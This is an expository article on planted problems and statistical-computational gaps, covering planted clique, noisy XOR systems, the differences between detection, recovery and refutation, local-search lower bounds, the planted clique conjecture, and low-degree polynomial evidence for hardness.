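# Planted problems and statistical-computational gaps

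## What a planted problem is

A planted problem is a computational problem whose instances are random except for a deliberately planted solution. The generator first draws the solution at random, then produces random data that depends on it. The solver sees only the data and must find the solution, or at least detect that one was planted.

Statisticians study such problems as simplified models of finding structure in noise, such as a close-knit group in a large network. Cryptographers are interested in them because they want secrets that are easy to plant and hard to find. Benchmark designers plant a solution to guarantee that an instance is solvable. *The solution space structure of planted constraint satisfaction problems with growing domains* (2021) notes that some random models produced almost no solvable instances once the instances grew large.

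In many planted problems, for some range of parameters, the data contain enough information to determine the secret, and an exhaustive search would find it, but no known algorithm does so in polynomial time. Researchers call this range a statistical-computational gap. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the instance.

### Two small instances

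We can make a random graph on four vertices by tossing a fair coin for each of the six pairs and joining the pair on heads. All 64 possible graphs are equally likely. We then choose three vertices at random, say 1, 3 and 4, and add any missing edges among them. These three vertices now form a clique, a set in which every pair is joined. The pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 2–4 keep their coin tosses. *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps* (Merrill and Tsilivis) introduces the subject with this example, which contains the two probability distributions that the rest of the subject depends on. The planted distribution P is the distribution of graphs produced by the whole procedure, and the null distribution Q is the distribution of graphs produced by the coin tosses alone.

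The puzzle makes little sense on four vertices, because 23 of the 64 coin-toss graphs contain a triangle by chance, and a solver who finds one cannot know whether anyone planted it. In a large graph, accidental cliques stay small, so a planted clique clearly bigger than these is the only one of its size.

The second example is a system of equations about parity. There are five variables, each 0 or 1, and the generator draws the secret x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1, x₅ = 0. It then picks triples of variables at random and writes down, for each triple, whether the sum is even (0) or odd (1):

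- A: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0
- B: x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 1
- C: x₂ + x₃ + x₅ = 1
- D: x₁ + x₄ + x₅ = 0
- E: x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = 1
- F: x₁ + x₂ + x₅ = 1

Under the null distribution, the triples are chosen in the same way, but there is no secret and a coin toss decides each right-hand side. With only equations A to E, nobody could tell the two cases apart, even in principle, because each of the 32 possible columns of right-hand sides has exactly one solution, so a random secret produces a uniformly random column. Equation F makes it possible to rule out a secret in some null systems. Adding A, B and D cancels the variables that occur twice and leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₅, the left-hand side of F, so the right-hand side of F has to be 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. In a null system, the right-hand side of F differs from the required sum half the time, and then no solution exists. If the system contains all ten triples of the five variables,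 only one null system in 32 has a solution.

This is an instance of 3-XOR. In k-XOR, each equation fixes the parity of k binary variables. (Most papers write the values as +1 and −1 and multiply them instead of adding, which is equivalent.) k-XOR is a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), which consists of a list of variables and many local constraints, each on a few of the variables. In k-SAT, the best-known CSP, each constraint requires at least one of k variables to take a stated value. An assignment gives every variable a value, and *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (2026) defines the value of an instance as the largest fraction of constraints that any assignment satisfies. An instance with value 1 is satisfiable.

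Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel variables, solves plain k-XOR quickly for every k. In noisy k-XOR, the generator also flips each right-hand side independently with some probability η below one half. Suppose it flips only equation C, whose right-hand side becomes 0. The six equations still have exactly one solution, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so elimination returns it with no sign of an error, even though it disagrees with the secret on three of the five variables.

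When the equations are noisy, a solver needs many more equations than variables and must look for an assignment that satisfies unusually many of them. *Quartic quantum speedups for planted inference* (Schmidhuber, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) measures the signal by the planted advantage, ρ = 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate. The secret assignment satisfies a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the equations on average. In a null system with far more equations than variables, hardly any assignment satisfies noticeably more than half of them. At a noise rate of 10 percent, the solver is therefore looking for an assignment that satisfies about 90 percent of the equations, where chance alone allows little more than 50 percent.

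### Detection, recovery and refutation

There are three things one might ask of an algorithm here, and people outside the field tend to run them together.

Detection means deciding whether an instance came from P or from Q. The usual standard, strong detection, requires that the probability of calling a planted instance null and the probability of calling a null instance planted both tend to zero as the size n of the instance grows. Recovery means finding the secret in an instance from P, either exactly or well enough to beat guessing by a fixed margin. (For even k, flipping all the variables of an XOR system leaves every parity unchanged, so the best anyone can do is to recover the secret up to that flip.)

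*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes a refuter as an algorithm that answers NO or MAYBE. It must answer MAYBE on every input that contains a solution, and it must answer NO with high probability (tending to 1) on inputs from Q. A NO therefore proves that the particular instance has no solution. The sum of A, B and D gives such a proof whenever it contradicts F.

When the equations are noisy, a contradiction among a few of them proves little, because planted systems contain contradictions too. The refuter has to bound the score of every assignment at once. In *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR* (Schmidhuber and Hastings, 2026), it outputs a number that is always an upper bound on the best advantage over guessing that any assignment achieves. When the instance is null, this number is small with high probability.

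An algorithm for recovery also gives one for detection. The detection algorithm runs the recovery algorithm on the instance, then guesses P if the output is a solution and Q otherwise. On a planted instance, the recovery algorithm finds the secret, which passes the check. On a null instance, no solution exists, so no output can pass. This argument requires that instances from Q have no solution, with high probability, and that there is a fast way to check a proposed solution. The four-vertex graphs violate the first condition, and the test would misclassify 23 of the 64 possible null graphs as planted. Checking a proposed clique means checking that every pair of its vertices is connected, and checking a solution to noisy XOR means counting the satisfied equations. As Wein points out, the argument is less clear when the algorithm recovers the secret only approximately, because an approximate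 solution may fail the check.

Refutation solves detection even more directly. The detection algorithm runs the refuter and guesses Q if it answers NO and P if it answers MAYBE. On a null instance, the refuter answers NO with high probability. On a planted instance, it must answer MAYBE because the instance contains a solution. This argument requires instances from P to contain the structure that the refuter rules out in instances from Q.

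So recovery and refutation are each at least as hard as detection, but solving one does not solve the other. A recovery algorithm that finds no clique in a null graph has not shown that there is none, because it may have missed one. A refuter run on a planted graph outputs MAYBE, which does not help locate the clique. Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, trace this to the fact that a recovery algorithm's success depends only on P and a refuter's success rate only on Q. Changing the null distribution therefore makes recovery no harder or easier. In some colouring problems, recovery becomes feasible at a lower signal than refutation does.

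Detection can be by far the easiest task. Bresler and Jiang study a variant of planted clique in which the k chosen vertices are more densely connected than the rest but need not form a clique, with edge probability p inside the group and q elsewhere. Counting all the edges in the graph can show that a group exists, but not where it is. With q = 1/2 and a group of n^(3/4) vertices, the count works once p − q exceeds roughly n^(−1/2), while the best known recovery algorithms need roughly n^(−1/4), which is much larger. *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023) calls the notion of a detection-recovery gap "arguably somewhat artificial", because it assumes a single canonical null distribution for the planted one. If the null graphs have the same expected number of edges as the planted graphs, the edge count stops working. But Wein notes that it sometimes seems difficult to close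 the gap completely while keeping the null distribution Q simple.

### Impossible, hard and easy

Every planted problem has a measure of signal strength, such as the size of the clique or the number of equations at a given noise rate. The statistical threshold is the signal strength above which a task is possible with unlimited computation. The computational threshold is the signal strength above which a known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. Each of the three tasks has its own pair of thresholds.

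The problem is impossible below the statistical threshold, hard between the statistical and computational thresholds, and easy above the computational threshold, where "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, however slow in practice. For detection in noisy 3-XOR at a fixed noise rate, Schmidhuber and colleagues place the statistical threshold at about n equations in n variables and the computational one at about n^(3/2). Ignoring constant factors, the thresholds for 10,000 variables are 10,000 and one million equations. For a clique hidden in a graph of a million vertices, the corresponding clique sizes are about 40 vertices and on the order of 1,000. Finding the secret takes slightly more data than detecting it. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) gives an upper bound on the order of n log n for the number of constraints needed to identify a planted assignment.

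Difficulty varies within the hard regime. Schmidhuber and Hastings analyse a family of algorithms with an adjustable level ℓ, whose running time grows like n raised to a multiple of ℓ. For 3-XOR, the number of equations they need falls in proportion to 1/√ℓ, so quadrupling ℓ halves the number of equations needed but raises the running time to roughly its fourth power.

The evidence for the three regimes also differs in strength. Researchers can prove that a task is impossible using statistical arguments, and they can prove that it is easy by analyzing a fast algorithm that solves it. But they call a task "hard" when people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one.

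### Why nobody can prove the hard regime hard

NP-hardness, complexity theory's best-known way of showing that a problem is hard, doesn't establish that a planted problem is hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard. But the algorithm in that definition has to succeed on every input, including graphs built specially to encode some other difficult problem, and coin tosses may almost never produce such a graph. NP-hardness is therefore a form of worst-case hardness, while the hardness of a planted problem is average-case. When a planted clique is large enough, fast algorithms find it in nearly all random graphs, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

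A direct proof of hardness would also prove that P ≠ NP (P here is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, not the planted distribution). If P equalled NP, any solution that is quick to check would be quick to find, and the hard regime would be empty. The proof would establish the stronger result that one-way functions exist, because a generator whose secrets nobody can efficiently recover is a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that no cryptographic task is possible without one-way functions.

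Bogdanov and Trevisan survey evidence against the most natural way to derive average-case hardness from the assumption that P and NP differ. This approach needs a reduction that turns an algorithm for typical instances into one for all instances of an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems in NP), and that chooses all its queries to the algorithm before receiving any answer. No such reduction exists unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses, which would contradict standard conjectures. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states the same consequence for one-way functions. Reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers remain possible, though nobody has found one. Lattices, which are regular grids of points in high dimension, provide an encouraging exception. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai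 showed that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst case of a related lattice problem, though that related problem is not known to be NP-complete.

Researchers have no proof of hardness, but they have several kinds of evidence, the oldest of which is the failure to find fast algorithms. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that after decades of effort there is still no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of size well below √n. This failure carries some weight because the problem is simple to state and widely studied, but a similar failure would carry much less for a model defined last year.

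Researchers can pick a class of algorithms broad enough to contain most of the methods that work on such problems, and prove that every algorithm in the class fails. The classes in use include local search, algorithms that see the data only through noisy averages (statistical query algorithms), a hierarchy of convex relaxations called sum-of-squares, and polynomials of low degree in the data, for which a quantity called the low-degree advantage measures how well they can separate P from Q. These theorems are unconditional, but they don't rule out algorithms outside the class, which sometimes do much better. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give the example of estimating a hidden signal in a symmetric four-dimensional array of side p. Statistical query algorithms need about p³ samples to do this with a reasonable number of queries, while methods based on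 the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix need about p². Similarly, Gaussian elimination solves noise-free XOR problems on which low-degree polynomials fail.

The remaining kind of evidence is the average-case reduction, an efficient map that turns random instances of one problem into random instances of another. If the first problem is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, so is the second, whereas other kinds of evidence cover only some class of algorithms. Such maps are difficult to construct because they have to produce the right probability distribution, noise included, without being given the secret's location. An ordinary NP-hardness reduction only has to produce some valid instance with the right answer. Bresler and Jiang call average-case reductions the strongest evidence available, but it is still conditional. Many of these reductions start from planted clique or a close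 variant, so a fast algorithm for small planted cliques would undercut the case for hardness in all the problems that depend on them.

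## Planted clique

Jerrum (1992) and Kučera (1995) introduced the planted clique problem. The generator works as in the four-vertex example, but it uses n vertices and picks k of them at random to form the clique. The usual notation is G(n, 1/2) for the null distribution and G(n, 1/2, k) for the planted one.

### The largest clique that arises by chance

A fixed set of k vertices forms a clique in a null graph with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2), because each of its k(k−1)/2 pairs needs a coin to land heads. There are at most n^k such sets, so the expected number of k-cliques is at most

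n^k · 2^(−k(k−1)/2) = 2^(k(log₂ n − (k−1)/2)).

The exponent turns negative once k exceeds 2 log₂ n + 1, and it falls quickly after that. The probability that a k-clique exists is at most the expected number of k-cliques. *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) uses this bound to show that for any fixed ε > 0, the largest clique in a null graph has at most (2 + ε) log₂ n vertices with high probability. The largest clique is also rarely much smaller than 2 log₂ n.

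For a million vertices, 2 log₂ n is about 40. The largest natural clique is a little smaller, because n^k counts each set of k vertices many times. With the exact number of sets, the expected number of 33-vertex cliques is about 130 and the expected number of 34-vertex cliques is about 1/2,200, so the largest natural clique nearly always has 33 vertices.

A planted clique clearly above this size is the largest in the graph, so an algorithm with unlimited time can find it. If k is below (2 − ε) log₂ n, the planted clique is one of many cliques of its size and cannot be distinguished from the others. Mao proves that in this range no test can even detect whether a clique was planted, regardless of its running time. The statistical threshold is therefore 2 log₂ n, far below the computational threshold of order √n.

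### Algorithms, from slowest to fastest

A solver can find the clique without trying every set of k vertices, because a small part of the clique is enough to identify the rest. Suppose the solver knows 2 log₂ n members. A vertex outside the clique has edges to all of them with probability 1/n², so their common neighbours are almost certainly the remaining members. The solver can therefore try every set of 2 log₂ n vertices and check whether the set and its common neighbours together form a k-clique. This takes n^O(log n) steps, a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still infeasible in practice, since a graph with a million vertices has about 10^192 subsets of size 40.

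Kučera's algorithm uses only the degree of each vertex, meaning its number of neighbours. A vertex outside the clique has about n/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A clique member has about k/2 more. With a million vertices and k = 1,000, members average 500 extra neighbours. This is exactly one standard deviation, so about 159,000 outsiders have a higher degree than the average member. For the k highest degrees to belong to the clique, k/2 has to exceed the largest random fluctuations among all n vertices, which requires k of order √(n log n). For a million vertices, k must be roughly 9,000.

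The spectral method gets rid of the logarithm by using all the pairs together. Let A be the n × n matrix with entry +1 for each joined pair, −1 for each unjoined pair and 0 on the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is the maximum of xᵀAx over all vectors x of length one, and the leading eigenvector attains this maximum. In a null graph, the signs mostly cancel for every choice of x, and the maximum is about 2√n. In a planted graph, let x equal 1/√k on the clique and 0 elsewhere. The k(k−1) entries inside the clique are all +1, so xᵀAx = k(k−1)/k = k − 1. When k is well above 2√n, this exceeds the maximum for a null graph, and the leading eigenvector must put much of its weight on the clique. For a million vertices, the null maximum is about 2,000, so the spectral method can detect a clique of 3,000, even though degrees alone would miss many of its members.

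The same calculation gives a refuter. Any graph that contains a k-clique has an eigenvalue of at least k − 1, so a largest eigenvalue of 2,000 proves that the graph has no clique of more than 2,001 vertices. This bound is very weak, since the largest clique has about 33 vertices.

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov turned the idea into a recovery algorithm in 1998. According to Wikipedia's *Planted clique*, the algorithm computes the eigenvector for the second-highest eigenvalue of the 0/1 adjacency matrix, since the highest mostly reflects the overall number of edges. It selects the k vertices with the largest coordinates in absolute value, then returns every vertex adjacent to at least three quarters of them. This last step corrects mistakes in the selection. If nearly all of the selected vertices are in the clique, a clique member is adjacent to nearly all of them and any other vertex to about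 half, so a threshold of three quarters safely separates the two groups.

They also showed how to find cliques of size ε√n for any constant ε > 0 by guessing part of the clique. Suppose the solver correctly guesses s members of the clique and discards every vertex that is not adjacent to all of them. This leaves the rest of the clique and only about n/2^s other vertices. The spectral method now needs a clique of order √(n/2^s), so every two guessed vertices halve the required size. Trying all guesses multiplies the running time by about n^s. To reach k = ε√n, the solver needs s proportional to log(1/ε), and the total time is n^O(log 1/ε). This is polynomial for every constant ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. For k = n^0.4, s has to grow like 0.2 log₂ n, and the running time becomes quasi-polynomial again.

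Deshpande and Montanari's message-passing algorithm finds planted cliques down to size √(n/e), about 607 for a million vertices, without any guessing. It keeps an estimate of how likely each vertex is to be in the clique and repeatedly updates it from the other vertices' estimates, correcting for the vertex's own earlier influence on them. The running time is nearly linear in the size of the graph. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The planted clique problem* lists as an open question whether any algorithm that fast can improve on √(n/e) by a constant factor. A better constant would be useful in practice but would not change the gap, since no polynomial-time algorithm is known for k = n^0.49.

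### What local search shows

Jerrum's 1992 paper was about the Metropolis process, an algorithm that keeps a clique, which can be empty, and picks a vertex at random at each step. If the vertex is outside the clique and adjacent to all its members, the algorithm adds it. If the vertex is already a member, the algorithm removes it with probability e^(−β), where a larger β (a lower temperature) makes removals rarer. Otherwise nothing changes. Over a long enough run, each clique C appears with probability proportional to e^(β|C|), so a larger clique is more likely to appear than a smaller one.

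Even without a planted clique, a search that adds one vertex at a time stops at about log₂ n vertices, because each added vertex halves the number of candidates that could still join. In a million-vertex graph, that is about 20 vertices, while the largest clique has 33. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques larger than log₂ n by a constant factor in G(n, 1/2). Jerrum proved that even with a planted clique of size n^α, for any α < 1/2, there is a starting clique from which the Metropolis process takes more than polynomial time to reach a clique of (1 + ε) log₂ n vertices.

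Papers often cite Jerrum's theorem on the Metropolis process as the first evidence that planted cliques smaller than √n are hard to find. That interpretation requires the process to succeed above √n, which Jerrum never proved. He wrote that a failure there would be "a severe indictment" of the method. Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022) proved in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* that it does fail. For a planted clique of size n^α, with any α < 1, there is a starting clique from which the process needs n^Ω(log n) steps to find even a small part of the planted clique. When α > 1/2, sorting the vertices by degree finds the entire planted clique.

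The argument is based on counting cliques. The process changes one vertex at a time, so to reach the planted clique it must at some point hold exactly r planted vertices, for every r up to k. Compare the cliques of some fixed size that contain r planted vertices with those that contain none. Drawing r vertices from the planted set instead of the whole graph multiplies the number of choices by about (k/n)^r. It also guarantees that r(r−1)/2 pairs are joined, which multiplies the count by 2^(r(r−1)/2). When r is a small multiple of log n, the decrease far outweighs the increase, so the process must pass through a bottleneck of relatively rare cliques. In a million-vertex graph with k = 1,000, there are more than a hundred billion 20-vertex cliques with no planted vertices for each one with ten.

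Changing the temperature does not help, because β affects cliques of the same size equally. Simulated tempering, a version of the process that moves between several temperatures as it runs, also fails because of the bottleneck.

Jerrum suspected that the empty clique was a bad starting point but could not prove it. Chen and colleagues prove it when β grows more slowly than log n, and also when it grows faster, in which case the process almost never removes a vertex. They leave open the case where β is of the same order as log n.

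All of this concerns very large n. Angelini, Fachin and de Feo (2021), in *Mismatching as a tool to enhance algorithmic performances of Monte Carlo methods*, predicted from simulations that Jerrum's process fails up to α of about 0.91, but warned that the exact figure might be an artefact of the graph sizes they could simulate. Chen and colleagues' theorem puts the threshold at 1. At a million vertices, n^0.9 is a quarter of the graph, so simulations have trouble distinguishing 0.91 from 1. The 2021 paper also reports that a differently weighted process, run at a deliberately "wrong" temperature, finds cliques of size down to order √n. The theorem covers that process too, but only from a badly chosen start, so it contradicts the simulations only in part.

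Gamarnik and Zadik (2019), in *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem*, study searches over all sets of k vertices, whether or not they are cliques. The search swaps one vertex at a time and favors sets with more edges inside. They ask whether the dense sets have the overlap gap property, which holds if every set above some density shares either few or many vertices with the planted clique. A search that starts with little overlap then has to pass through sparser sets before it can reach the planted clique, which takes exponentially long at low temperature.

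To find where the gap occurs, they bound the number of edges in the densest set that contains exactly z planted vertices, using the same kind of first-moment count that gave 2 log₂ n. The bound dips in the middle as z increases, for all k up to about n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million vertices. So this search should also fail at values of k far above √n.

Their remedy is to search among sets larger than the clique. If k is above √n and the sets have more than about n²/k² vertices (ignoring logarithms), the dip disappears and the bound rises steadily with z, so a search for denser sets moves towards the clique. For k = 4,000 in a million-vertex graph, the sets need more than about 62,500 vertices. Below √n, enlarging the sets also removes the dip, but the bound then falls with z, and the densest sets avoid the clique. With larger sets allowed, the bound therefore changes direction at √n,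 the expected threshold.

Much of this picture is conjecture. The curve is only an upper bound on the true densities, and Gamarnik and Zadik's proof that the gap exists covers only sets of up to about n^0.0917 vertices. The failure up to n^(2/3) depends on the bound being close to the true densities in the rest of the range. *Densest Subgraphs of a Dense Erdős-Rényi Graph. Asymptotics, Landscape and Universality* (2022) has since added theorems that establish an overlap gap for planted clique.

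*Finding planted cliques using Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu, 2023) gives a local search that does work. It moves over vertex subsets of any size and penalizes each missing edge. According to *A short review on the maximum clique problem algorithms* (2024), it finds cliques down to order √n in a number of steps proportional to n, from a starting set that contains no information about the clique. But if it starts from the empty set, it misses every clique that makes up a vanishing fraction of the graph.

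The clique size below which local search fails is therefore nearly n, n^(2/3) or √n, depending on which sets the search may visit and where it starts. The failure of any one version is poor evidence about polynomial-time algorithms in general. It seems more significant that the repaired versions have the same √n limit as the spectral method and message passing, which work quite differently.

### The conjecture and its equivalent forms

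The planted clique conjecture, as stated in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024), is that for every constant α between 0 and 1/2, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm has an even chance of finding a planted clique of size k = n^(1/2−α) once n is large. The conjecture only concerns sizes smaller than √n by a power of n, so it is consistent with polynomial-time algorithms that find cliques of size √n/100, or even √n/log n. The main evidence for it is the failure of restricted classes of algorithms, including sum-of-squares programs and low-degree polynomials.

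Work that builds on the conjecture usually assumes the detection version, in which no efficient algorithm can tell G(n, 1/2, k) from G(n, 1/2) with an advantage of 1/3. The advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the algorithm outputs "planted" on the two kinds of graph. The hardness of detection seems to be a stronger assumption than the hardness of recovery, since a recovery algorithm can be turned into a detection algorithm. Proving the two assumptions equivalent requires showing how to use a detection algorithm to find the clique.

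An almost perfect detector can be used to recover the clique. For each vertex v, the solver runs the detector on the subgraph of vertices not adjacent to v. If v belongs to the clique, this subgraph contains no other members and is purely random; otherwise, it contains about half of the clique and is about half the size of the original graph. The solver can therefore tell whether v is a member, and repeating this for every vertex recovers the clique. But the detector has to be right all n times, so one that errs on a third of its inputs is not reliable enough. Hirahara and Shimizu report that earlier reductions of recovery to detection either assumed a success probability of 1 − 1/n² or made the clique much smaller.

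They get around this by first making weak algorithms reliable. One of their tools, the shrinking reduction, starts from a graph on N vertices and runs the weak detector on many random subsets of n vertices, with n somewhat smaller than N. It compares how often the detector outputs "planted" on these subsets and on fresh coin-toss graphs. Averaging the unreliable answers reduces the probability of error to exp(−N^c) for some constant c > 0, which is small enough for the vertex-by-vertex method.

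The embedding reduction boosts the success probability of recovery algorithms that rarely succeed. It places the given graph at a random position inside a larger coin-toss graph, runs the algorithm, and repeats with fresh coin tosses. An algorithm that succeeds on only one graph in N^c thus gets many nearly independent chances to find the same hidden clique. Any k-clique it finds must be the hidden one, because there is no other clique of that size. The larger graph needs to exceed the original by only a logarithmic factor, so the clique hardly shrinks relative to √n.

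With these tools, Hirahara and Shimizu prove that many versions of the conjecture are equivalent. If a polynomial-time algorithm found cliques of size n^(1/2−α) with probability as low as 1/n^100, another would find cliques of size n^(1/2−α′), for a possibly different constant α′ > 0, with probability exponentially close to 1. The equivalent versions include the detection and recovery versions stated above, and the claim that no efficient algorithm finds a clique of even (2 + β) log₂ n vertices in a planted graph, for any constant β > 0.

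Detection does differ from recovery in how small the chance of success can be. Planting a clique adds about k²/4 edges on average, so counting edges always gives a slight advantage, of order k²/n when k is below √n. With 100 planted vertices in a million, the clique adds about 2,500 edges to a total whose standard deviation is about 350,000, so the advantage is about 0.3 percentage points. Under one published conjecture, no efficient algorithm gets an advantage of more than 1/n. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that edge counting refutes this conjecture, but they also show how to repair the results that relied on it.

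They prove that edge counting is essentially optimal if the planted clique conjecture holds, since any detector whose advantage beat k²/n by a power of n could be amplified into one that refutes the conjecture. This result is for the variant in which each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n. When the clique size is fixed exactly, they leave open whether the advantage must be small for k between n^(1/3) and √n. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) looks for ways of planting that are harder to detect. It constructs, without any unproved assumption, a "hard-core" planted distribution, on which low-degree polynomials have almost no advantage.

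Another equivalent form of the conjecture replaces random graphs with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. A typical coin-toss graph has no description shorter than its list of coin tosses, one bit per pair. A planted clique allows a slightly shorter description, which names the k members instead of listing the k(k−1)/2 pairs among them. For 100 members in a million vertices, naming them takes about 1,470 bits and saves 4,950. Naming the members starts to save more bits than it uses at about the size of the largest natural clique, because this comparison is equivalent to the first-moment count. In this form, the conjecture is that finding a large clique is hard in the worst case among graphs that are otherwise nearly incompressible.

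This is closer to NP-hardness than anything else known about the problem. Approximating the largest clique is NP-hard on general graphs, and Hirahara and Shimizu regard the restriction to incompressible graphs as the only essential difference between the two problems. Nobody has shown that the problem stays NP-hard under that restriction, and graphs built to encode another hard problem tend to be compressible.

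Refutation has its own group of equivalent statements. An algorithm that refutes k-cliques for k = n^(1/2−α) on even a small fraction (n^(−c)) of random graphs from G(n, 1/2) can be converted into one that works on nearly all of them. Such an algorithm would disprove the planted clique conjecture, because refutation gives detection. Detection is not known to give refutation, so refutation could remain hard even if planted cliques could be found efficiently.

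## Low-degree polynomials as a test of hardness

Fast algorithms for planted clique may count edges, compare vertex degrees or compute eigenvectors, and polynomials can do all of these. Give each pair of vertices i, j a variable Y_ij, equal to +1 if an edge joins them and −1 if not. The sum of these variables determines the number of edges and is a polynomial of degree 1. Counting triangles takes products of three variables, which have degree 3, and counting copies of any pattern with d edges takes degree d. Researchers use this degree as a stand-in for running time, so they treat a proof that no low-degree polynomial solves a problem as evidence that no fast algorithm does. The method grew out of pseudo-calibration, a technique for proving that sum-of-squares programs fail.

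### The low-degree advantage

A polynomial f detects well if its means under P and Q are far apart relative to its standard deviation under each. Testing f against a cutoff halfway between the two means then rarely leads to an error. In Wein's terminology, f strongly separates P and Q if the gap between the means, divided by the larger standard deviation, tends to infinity as n grows. It weakly separates them if this ratio stays above some positive constant.

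To rule out such polynomials, researchers bound a simpler quantity, the low-degree advantage:

Adv(D) = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / sd_Q(f).

Here E is the mean, sd is the standard deviation, and the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D. Leaving out the standard deviation under P can only make the ratio larger. So if Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates P and Q, and if it tends to zero, none separates them even weakly. (Wein and many others do not subtract the mean under Q, which gives √(1 + Adv(D)²) instead. Both differ from the advantage of a yes-or-no detector, which is a difference between two probabilities.)

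We can also write the advantage in terms of the likelihood ratio L(Y) = P(Y)/Q(Y), which is how many times more likely the data Y are under P than under Q. Weighting by L turns a mean under Q into a mean under P, so E_P[f] = E_Q[L·f]. Subtracting a constant from f changes neither the gap nor the standard deviation, so we can assume E_Q[f] = 0. The gap is then E_Q[(L − 1)·f].

This expression behaves like the inner product of two vectors, L − 1 and f. The length, or norm, of a function g is ‖g‖ = √E_Q[g²], so the standard deviation of f under Q is its norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product divided by the norm of f is at most ‖L − 1‖, and it reaches this value when f is a multiple of L − 1. If f has degree at most D, only the part of L with degree at most D affects the inner product. Calling this truncated likelihood ratio L≤D, we get

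Adv(D) = ‖L≤D − 1‖.

Computing the norm is easy when the entries of the data are independent under Q. For a set S of pairs of vertices, let χ_S be the product of the variables Y_ij over the pairs in S. In a coin-toss graph, every χ_S with S nonempty has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two different ones are uncorrelated. They therefore act as perpendicular axes of length one. The coordinate of L along the axis χ_S is E_Q[L·χ_S], which equals E_P[χ_S], and Pythagoras's theorem gives

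Adv(D)² = Σ (E_P[χ_S])²,

where the sum runs over all nonempty sets S of at most D pairs. Nobody has to write down L itself.

A large advantage does not show that detection is possible. If P rarely produces an instance on which f is enormous, the mean of f under P rises even though typical planted instances look no different from null ones. This happens in some versions of sparse regression and group testing. The usual remedy is to remove the rare event from P and compute the advantage again. A polynomial that separated the original P from Q would also separate the modified P from Q, so a bounded advantage for the modified problem rules out such a polynomial for the original.

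### The calculation for planted clique

To apply the formula, we need the mean of χ_S in a planted graph. If S contains a pair that is not inside the clique, that pair is a fair coin toss independent of the others, and the mean is 0. If all the pairs lie inside the clique, every factor is +1 and so is the product. The mean of χ_S is therefore the probability that the clique contains every vertex that S touches. Writing |V(S)| for the number of these vertices, this is about (k/n)^|V(S)|, and so

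Adv(D)² ≈ Σ (k/n)^(2|V(S)|).

There are about n²/2 single edges, each touching two vertices, and about n³/6 triangles, each touching three. Their contributions are

- single edges: (n²/2) · (k/n)⁴ = (k²/n)²/2
- triangles: (n³/6) · (k/n)⁶ = (k²/n)³/6

The edge and triangle terms both tend to zero exactly when k²/n does, which means that k is far below √n. In a graph with a million vertices, a clique of 100 vertices gives 0.00005 for the edges and less than a millionth for the triangles. The square root of 0.00005 is about 0.007, so this clique shifts the average edge count by about 0.7 percent of a standard deviation. In the same graph, a clique of 1,000 vertices gives terms of 1/2 and 1/6, and a clique of 10,000 gives 5,000 and about 170,000.

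Any other pattern with v vertices has at most n^v copies and contributes at most (k²/n)^v, so for k far below √n the contribution of every fixed pattern vanishes too. But the number of patterns grows quickly, since v vertices allow 2^(v(v−1)/2) graphs. With k = n^(1/2−ε), the number of graphs outweighs the factor (k²/n)^v once v exceeds about 4ε log₂ n. Typical graphs of that size have on the order of log² n edges, and a limit on D excludes them. Mao proves that Adv(D) tends to zero for k ≤ n^(1/2−ε) as long as D grows more slowly than (log n / log log n)². When k is far above √n, the edge count, which has degree 1, separates P and Q strongly.

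With no limit on the degree, the same sum gives the statistical threshold of 2 log₂ n. Patterns with more than k vertices contribute nothing because they cannot fit inside the clique. Below the threshold, the remaining terms still tend to zero.

### From degree to running time

A polynomial of constant degree has only polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time if the coefficients are easy to compute. The less obvious claim is that polynomials of degree about log n can do everything polynomial-time algorithms can do on problems of this kind.

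The main reason for choosing log n is the spectral method. Suppose an n × n symmetric matrix M has entries that are constant-degree polynomials in the data. Under Q, all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Under P, one eigenvalue equals 1 + ε. The trace of M^(2m), the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power 2m. Under Q this is at most n, and under P it is at least (1 + ε)^(2m). The planted value is larger once

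m > log n / (2 log(1 + ε)).

The trace is a polynomial in the data whose degree is proportional to m, so a degree of order log n suffices for any fixed ε. With a million rows and a planted eigenvalue of 2, the 20th power is enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With a planted eigenvalue of 1.1, it takes about the 146th power.

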